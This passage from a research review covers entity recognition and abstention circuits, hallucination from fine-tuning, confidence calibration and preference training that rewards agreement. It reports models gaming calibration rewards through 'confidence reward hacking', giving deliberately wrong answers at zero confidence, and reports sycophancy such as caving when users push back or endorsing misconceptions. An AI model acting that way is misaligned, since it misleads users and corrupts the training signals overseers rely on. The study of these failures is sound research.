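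In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured Gemma 2 2B's activity along a direction that favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". In the base model, questions about real entities scored as more cautious than questions about invented ones. After instruction tuning, questions about invented entities scored as more cautious. The base model already distinguished the two groups, and post-training apparently connected the unfamiliar one to cautious wording.

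### The "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how recognition leads to abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more interpretable substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features, and used it to draw a graph of which features raise or lower others on a given prompt. They then changed features in the original model to test the graph's predictions.

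One of their examples is "Michael Batkin", a name the model does not recognise. As the start of a plain text, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" led Haiku to continue with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The graph suggests the following steps:

1. The conversation format, with a user's question and an assistant about to reply, activates a group of "can't answer" features. They are apparently on by default, whatever the question.
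2. The unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The question's mention of sport activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them and the reply opens with an apology.
4. If the question names Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

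When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes made Haiku produce words such as "Hypothetical".

This circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they weakened the "can't answer" features. Once the model had begun to answer, a famous title from Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

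The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. None of the "known answer" features was active, and Haiku responded that it couldn't confidently name one. When the researchers activated those features, Haiku gave a made-up title.

These few examples show that the circuit exists but not how often it determines an answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku abstain when asked about Michael Jordan, so other mechanisms must contribute.

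A small replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found no default abstention in the base model, which is expected if abstention comes from post-training. Doubling the strength of the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%. Those features probably include knowledge of basketball as well as recognition of Jordan, so the test doesn't isolate familiarity. Removing 106 features shared by three famous names did less damage than removing 535 random ones, which may mean that recognition in that model is spread over many features.

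### Familiar names and missing facts

The Karpathy error belongs to a broader class. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two open models complete 12,293 factual statements. For each error, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. One example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others, such as invented birthplaces for people who rarely appeared in its training data.

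Associated errors looked much like correct recall inside the model, so detectors that read internal signals had trouble catching them. The similarity partly follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, but other measures also showed it, including the strength of the model's internal response to the name. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In Llama, detectors scored about 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones.

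Cheang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained models to abstain. After training on unassociated errors, a model abstained on 82% of such cases. After training on associated errors, it abstained on only 33%. An intervention that uses familiarity to decide when to abstain is therefore likely to miss many errors about famous subjects. Associated errors made up 1% of responses about the least popular subjects and 14% about the most popular, though unassociated errors were still more common among the most popular, at 34%.

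### From recognition to abstention in other models

A model can have a recognition signal without using it to decide when to abstain. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models from four families on questions about Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, some of them invented. A probe could distinguish real names from invented ones before the answer began, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each family. Yet three of those four models never abstained in 1,600 answers each, even when the name was invented. The exception, Gemma-4-12B, abstained in 52–64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities. Its training seems to have made it especially cautious about biographies.

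*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark, found a similar difference in behaviour between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. Kazei (2026) notes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that during post-training, Llama 3's developers looked for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to decline them, which may explain the difference.

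Steering also affects abstention in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. When Brzezinka pushed the model's activity towards "unfamiliar", abstention on well-known athletes rose from 24% to 100%. A push towards "familiar" cut abstention on unknown and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent false biographies. Pushes of equal size in random directions never caused an abstention and often reduced the output to nonsense. The test covered only 42 athletes per group. The push also continued throughout each reply, so the test doesn't show that the model's natural signal has the same effect.

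Galeone and colleagues reached a conflicting result. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe separated invented from real entities perfectly, but amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not make the model abstain more often. The choice of layer may explain the conflict. Brzezinka's familiarity direction came from a middle layer, but Galeone and colleagues took their feature from layer 22 of 26. That is after layers 18 and 20, where Ferrando and colleagues found two important fact-retrieving heads in the same model. A feature that late may reflect recognition without influencing retrieval.

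Researchers can also overcount abstentions if they judge replies by their opening words. Kazei altered the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, until every reply opened like an abstention, but only about a third of the replies went on to abstain, and the rest returned to giving an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal activity produced abstentions at the same rate, so the internal change seems to have affected little beyond the opening. All 147 of the model's spontaneous abstentions were on questions about the period after its training data ended, and nearly all questions of that kind named a year. A date in the question may therefore have prompted many of these abstentions.

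Most of these experiments concern named entities, but a question can also be unanswerable because a passage lacks the necessary information. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied such questions in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the reply began, they subtracted the score of the most likely token that would open an abstention from the score of the most likely token that would open an answer. A positive difference predicts an answer, and the prediction matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time. The difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still zero or positive for 27% of them.

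In these models, the parts that favour answering act in earlier layers, and the parts that favour abstaining act later, often without changing the outcome. Haiku's circuit seems to work the other way round, with abstention as the default until recognition switches it off. The difference may come from the models or the questions, but it is a reason not to assume every assistant has Haiku's circuit. Nguyen and colleagues describe the late signals as often insufficient, but amplifying the parts that favour abstaining a thousandfold barely reduced false answers, so weak signals can't be the whole problem.

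A small classifier that read the activity of the same parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at choosing between answering and abstaining. Similar gains appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The models contained information that could have improved their decisions, but they did not make full use of it.

Instead of giving a specific answer or abstaining, a model could give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be true. But *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that models strongly prefer specific completions whether or not they know the entity, even though a probe can distinguish known entities from unknown ones.

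Some evidence suggests that the signal carries across languages. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found it in the middle and upper-middle layers for every language tested, with a structure similar enough to transfer between them. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and applied them to English ones, and vice versa, and the probes kept 96–101% of their AUROC. But the names in the questions were the same in both languages, so this result mainly shows that the signal doesn't depend on the language of the rest of the question.

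The evidence on reasoning models comes from their behaviour. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that they hallucinate more about non-existent things than other models do. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. Reasoning training might weaken a model's recognition of what it knows, or it might only weaken the effect of that recognition on the answer, and error rates alone can't show which.

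### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

If post-training connects recognition to abstention, it can also teach a model to guess when it doesn't recognise a subject. Suppose the example answers include the true birthday of an obscure botanist who never appeared in the base model's training data. The model can't derive the date from what it has learned, but it can reduce its loss by learning to answer birthday questions about unfamiliar people with a plausible date.

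Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B, now a very old model. They fine-tuned copies of it on three versions of a trivia dataset. The first version gave the true answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the third assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random. On unfamiliar test questions, the first copy gave wrong answers and the second mostly abstained. The third abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Examples of abstention therefore teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions only if the questions in those examples are unfamiliar to it.

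Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, but when abstaining scored zero, it learned to abstain.

Unfamiliar facts can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on mixtures of known and unknown facts. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced it in repeated attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its test accuracy closely followed the formula

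accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples it had learned, each as a share of the training set. In the extreme case, they trained the model only on unknown facts. With training stopped at its best point, the model still got 95.6% of the test facts it had reliably known before. After 50 passes through the data, it got only 55.8%. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown examples. Training only on facts that the model always recalled was not ideal either. Facts that it recalled sometimes gave better overall accuracy, 43.6% against 40.5%.

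Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in newer Qwen and Llama models and looked for its cause. As the main test model learned new facts, its accuracy on facts it had known but not practised fell by about 15 percentage points. This did not happen when the training data contained only known facts. The researchers then taught models invented facts about name-like strings, such as "Bergadena", or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The name-like strings caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts, while the identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts.

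If a general habit of answering without knowledge had caused the forgetting, both kinds of string should have produced it. Kaplan and colleagues conclude instead that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who measured answers to questions the model had never been able to answer, rather than the loss of facts it had known. Kaplan and colleagues reduced that loss to about 2 points with *self-distillation*, which penalises the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts.

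In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how learning new facts harms a model internally. They trained models on invented biographies, mostly using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with key checks on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Learning unfamiliar facts made the model attend less to the person's name when it answered, and its accuracy fell as that attention fell. The harm was worst when every example of one kind of fact, such as people's universities, was new, even if there were few examples. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the attention and accuracy.

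This resembles the effect of the unknown-name direction in Gemma 2, which also reduced attention to the name. But in fine-tuning, the name may remain familiar. The recognition features would then keep the "can't answer" features off even though the model failed to retrieve the fact, as in the Karpathy example. Dang and colleagues measured attention and accuracy but not recognition, so their results do not rule this out.

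## Confidence language: why sure wording and knowledge come apart

A model that doesn't know a botanist's birthday would do less harm if it said its answer was a guess. *Confidence language* is the wording a model uses to show how sure it is, from flat assertion to hedges and stated percentages. Training can shape this wording separately from what the model knows, because the model learns how sure to sound partly from human writing and partly from which answers people prefer.

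### Three meanings of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for three different things. *Token probability* is the probability a model gives to the words of its answer as it produces them. An *internal signal* is a pattern in the model's activity that a probe can use to estimate whether the answer is right. *Stated confidence* is the phrase or number the user reads, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "90%". The model generates that "90%" as text, and it need not match the token probability of the answer it describes.

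Confidence is *calibrated* if it agrees with the actual rate of being right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says "90%" each time and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example every answer falls in one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

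If a model were right 60% of the time and said "60%" every time, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't use its stated confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as chance. To be useful, confidence has to match accuracy on average and also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether a model is right, even when other confidence measures work. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, on pictures degraded in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when poor light cut its accuracy to 22%. A confidence measure computed from the same predictions separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99.

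*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found a weaker version of this split when models tried to produce a target word. Signals computed from the model predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.84, while the model's own rating from 0 to 100 did no better than chance. But the failure rate of five other models on the same item predicted failure better than any probe, so the probes may partly detect which words are hard for models in general.

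Stated confidence does partly reflect the model's internal state, though. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's internal activity just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a measure based on token probabilities. The two overlapped little, so each seems to reflect a different part of the internal state. That state only weakly predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. High stated confidence may indicate little more than that the model is going to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in 14 of 16 comparisons on reasoning models, stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model went on to answer or abstain than to whether it was correct.

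### How training comes to favour sure wording

Models sound sure partly because they imitate the wording of their training text. An encyclopaedia writer looks up a birth date and then states it without hedging. A model trained on such entries can learn the unhedged phrasing without learning the date. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite earlier work suggesting that models copy how humans express certainty. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) offers limited direct evidence from pretraining. It followed a model as it trained on classical Chinese. A measure of the model's factual knowledge rose steadily, but the model expressed uncertainty about unfamiliar material only 2–8% of the time, with no upward trend. The researchers tracked just three items, so the result is only suggestive.

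Preference training adds a stronger push toward confident wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research showing that the people who compare answers for preference datasets tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to score answers higher for sounding sure.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took pairs of answers from a standard test set, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer, with a random high score from 7 to 10 or a random low score from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether people had preferred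 or rejected that answer. When the rejected answer had the high score and the preferred answer the low one, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than they had without the scores.

The bias also applies to ordinary hedges, and it persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a leading benchmark. It compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". A reward model that can do the task should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. All five scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average.

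Fein and colleagues then intervened on the reward models. They averaged the difference in internal activity between hedged and flat answers to get a direction p, and removed it from the activity h:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength of the removal. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%. Afterwards, each model preferred flat wording on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where it ranked them wrongly. The reward models apparently had some information about their own reliability, which the general preference for flat wording had masked.

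Unlike Fein and colleagues, Leng and colleagues trained assistants with these reward models. They trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. The first copy was trained with an ordinary reward model, and the second with one that the researchers had further trained to prefer high confidence scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the first copy had an ECE of 0.22 and the second 0.12, though both were about 77% accurate. On science questions, the ECE was 0.10 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Since only the reward model differed, this is good evidence that a reward model's bias can cause an assistant to overstate its confidence.

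Preference training sometimes lowers calibration error. Leng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B in the ordinary way, with no prompts about confidence, and its ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the version before preference training. This was partly because the model got better at the tasks. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 both before and after training, which suggests that the model's stated confidence was near 100% each time and that its calibration improved only because it was right more often.

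### What happens to a base model's calibration

Base models tend to have well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, as one would expect from training that fits probabilities to text. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that a model looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Setting the *temperature* to 2.5 largely fixed this. The temperature divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities, so a value of 2.5 flattens the probabilities without changing their order. At least in that early model, RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences between answers instead of destroying the information in them.

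Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in six more recent open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained versions. It rose to 0.22 when the researchers put the questions in the chat format assistants normally use. Average accuracy improved by about five percentage points over the same steps. The post-trained versions had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which kind raised the ECE.

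*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a large Llama model's token probabilities, but that several commercial models stated percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. The two measures may draw on different parts of the model's internal state, in which case training that exaggerates one need not exaggerate the other equally. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* also found some advantage for stated confidence in newer reasoning models, where it separated right from wrong answers better than a measure based on token probabilities in four of seven comparisons.

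Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the opposite result. In the chat format, the post-trained models' stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, far worse than the 0.22 for their token probabilities. Their method explains at least part of the difference, because they asked for a separate percentage for each of four options, three of which were wrong. The stated percentages added up to more than 100%, which token probabilities can't do. So the result doesn't refute the 2023 finding about answers that models choose themselves. Even where stated percentages are the better measure, they may still be too high.

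### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' main finding is that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. They then measured the model's confidence in three ways. The first, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether the answer is right. For the other two, the model rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either as a percentage or with one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

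Models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own, by 16 percentage points on average with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. The researchers call this *ownership bias*. A sycophantic model would do the opposite and rate the user's answer more highly. The same pattern appeared in mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, also showed it, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

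The researchers attribute the bias to the model treating the fact that it gave an answer as a sign that it was confident. But in the multiple-choice tests, they inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the model would not have chosen most of them. The bias evidently depends on an answer's position in the conversation, whether or not the model produced it. The wording of the question may also contribute, because the researchers asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

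This suggests a simple remedy of presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking for a confidence rating. The table shows average ECE on MMLU, where lower is better.

| How the model expresses confidence | Base model | Post-trained, answer shown as its own | Post-trained, answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
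| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The improvement is large for a method that needs no training, but it may come mostly from lower overall confidence. Three quarters of the options were wrong, so anything that made a model less confident would have reduced its ECE. With phrases, confidence fell by 27 points and ECE by 26. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also saw no clear separation between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers, so a user who needs to know which answers to doubt may gain much less than the table suggests.

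### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards normally pays for a correct answer and ignores the confidence that comes with it. A developer can change this with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best average score only to someone who states their true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − z)², where q is the stated confidence, z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the average score is

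p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.33 on average if it says "90%" and 0.24 if it says "60%". Other plausible formulas fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and z, the same model would do best by claiming 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with the usual reward for a correct answer:

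reward = z − (q − z)².

A model that states its true chance p of being right scores p² on average. This increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. With the ordinary reward, the model reached 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. These figures fit a model that always claims 100% confidence. With the combined reward, it reached 62.1% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

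Models trained with the new reward also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty, which might have caused the improvement by itself. But the same instructions only reduced the ECE of the model trained with the ordinary reward from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward. The gain carried over only partly to six other datasets, where the average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the base model.

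### Confidence reward hacking

A reward for calibration can teach a model to give wrong answers. Suppose a developer trains a model using only the Brier score. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, its average penalty is at least 0.25. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, the penalty is zero because its confidence is accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only the Brier score, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

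Adding a reward for correctness stops a model from giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence only if the reward is large enough. Tan and colleagues tested a version in which the calibration penalty counted double, z − 2(q − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model that states its true chance p of being right scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores 0. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the model trained this way got 53% of easy questions right, against 63% for a model rewarded only for correctness. On hard questions, it got 10% right, against 21%. Accuracy fell most on the questions the model was least likely to get right, as the formula predicts.

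The same reward had almost no effect on accuracy in one mathematics dataset and reduced it to near zero in another, so the formula shows when hacking increases the reward but not when a model will learn to do it. Tan and colleagues also count answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence as hacking, though users might welcome that response. It is a fault here because the reward leads the model to give up on questions that it would often have answered correctly.

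Tan and colleagues derive general conditions for a reward that avoids the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. There must be a function h(c), never above zero, such that

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c),

where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change with c. This makes the true chance of success the best confidence to state. In addition, as c approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. In the family z − k(q − z)², a right answer with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns zero, so the reward is safe only if k is 1 or less. Damani and colleagues' reward has k = 1, exactly at the limit. It is also equivalent to the threshold marking that Kalai and colleagues propose, averaged over many thresholds with more weight on low ones.

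### Why stated confidence stays bunched

Even a well-designed reward can act only on the outputs the model produces during training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, and that much of this concentration at higher values remained after reinforcement learning.

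The reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the outputs it samples. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model outputs confidence value i, uᵢ the average reward for outputting it, and J the model's average reward overall. The push towards that value is πᵢ(uᵢ − J). Suppose the true chance of success is 30%, but the model outputs "95%" in 999 of 1,000 answers and "30%" in the other. Under the Brier score, the push towards "30%" is about 0.0004. If the model already output "30%" in a tenth of its answers, the push would be about 90 times as strong.

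Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This bunching of confidence scores limits improvement but doesn't prevent it. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.82 after this training, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

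Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. They then balance the examples so every target value is equally common. They train the model to imitate the reasoning only in right answers, so that it learns to doubt its mistakes without learning to repeat them. With this preparation, the ECE after reinforcement learning fell from 0.14 to 0.09 in mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy in both.

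### Whether better wording reduces false beliefs

How sure a model sounds should depend on how likely it is to be right. "Paris" is a better answer to a question about the capital of France than "I'm not certain, but possibly Paris". If the model never learned a date, "I think it was 14 March 1871, but I'm not sure" is still probably false despite the hedge. A model trained to hedge everything would hedge both answers, so the user couldn't tell which one to check.

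A model can also have accurate internal confidence but fail to express it to the user. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% internal confidence in each answer and gets 35 right, but words every answer as "The answer is X". By the usual measures it is perfectly calibrated, yet a user who trusts the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. This is a philosophical argument, not an experiment, but it shows why a low expected calibration error (ECE) for token probabilities is weak evidence that an assistant doesn't mislead people.

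Asking the model for a numerical confidence rating does not necessarily solve this. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence depended mainly on whether its final answer looked plausible. Such a rating would be low for an absurd date for the botanist's birthday, but not for a plausible wrong one.

Correcting the wording leaves the answers largely unchanged. After training with the combined reward, Damani and colleagues' model still got 38% of its HotpotQA answers wrong, slightly more than the model trained with the ordinary reward, but it now gave a useful warning that an answer might be wrong.

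A system can use that warning to make fewer false statements. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 30% confidence, of which 15 are right. Withholding the less confident half cuts the number of false answers from 40 to 5, but also removes 15 correct ones. Damani and colleagues also used confidence to choose among several sampled answers to the same question. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence produced the right answer more often than a simple majority vote did.

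If the warning goes to a person instead, its effect depends on how they respond. *U-Lens* (2026) summarises research showing that hedges and confidence statements can change how much people trust, rely on and agree with a model. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a model's help, found that more detailed warnings could backfire. When individual tokens were marked as uncertain, participants agreed with the model more often but were no better at spotting its errors. When the relations between parts of an answer were marked, participants clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

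## How preference training rewards agreement

Reward models tend to score confident wording above hedged wording, and they can also score agreement with the user above disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think it does, but I'm not sure". If raters comparing answers choose "yes" slightly more often than the correct "no", a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement higher. Preference training will then make the language model agree with users more often, even though no rater meant to encourage flattery.

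### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so the researchers examined what that feedback rewarded.

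"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd-workers' comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

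Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the endorsements, because people had written the bare corrections, whereas each endorsement was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

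Crowd-workers also preferred corrections that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Their errors therefore suggest that persuasive falsehoods are hard to spot, rather than that people like being agreed with.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. It examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website who compare two models' answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment contains comparisons by raters in five countries. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how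 much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreeing is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But the figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the largest in the table, and a reward model trained on those votes could learn to favour agreement where it does harm. The researchers note that even a dataset full of valid claims carries some risk, because a reward model may learn from it to reward agreement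 in general. They did not train models on the three datasets, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### How optimisation increases agreement

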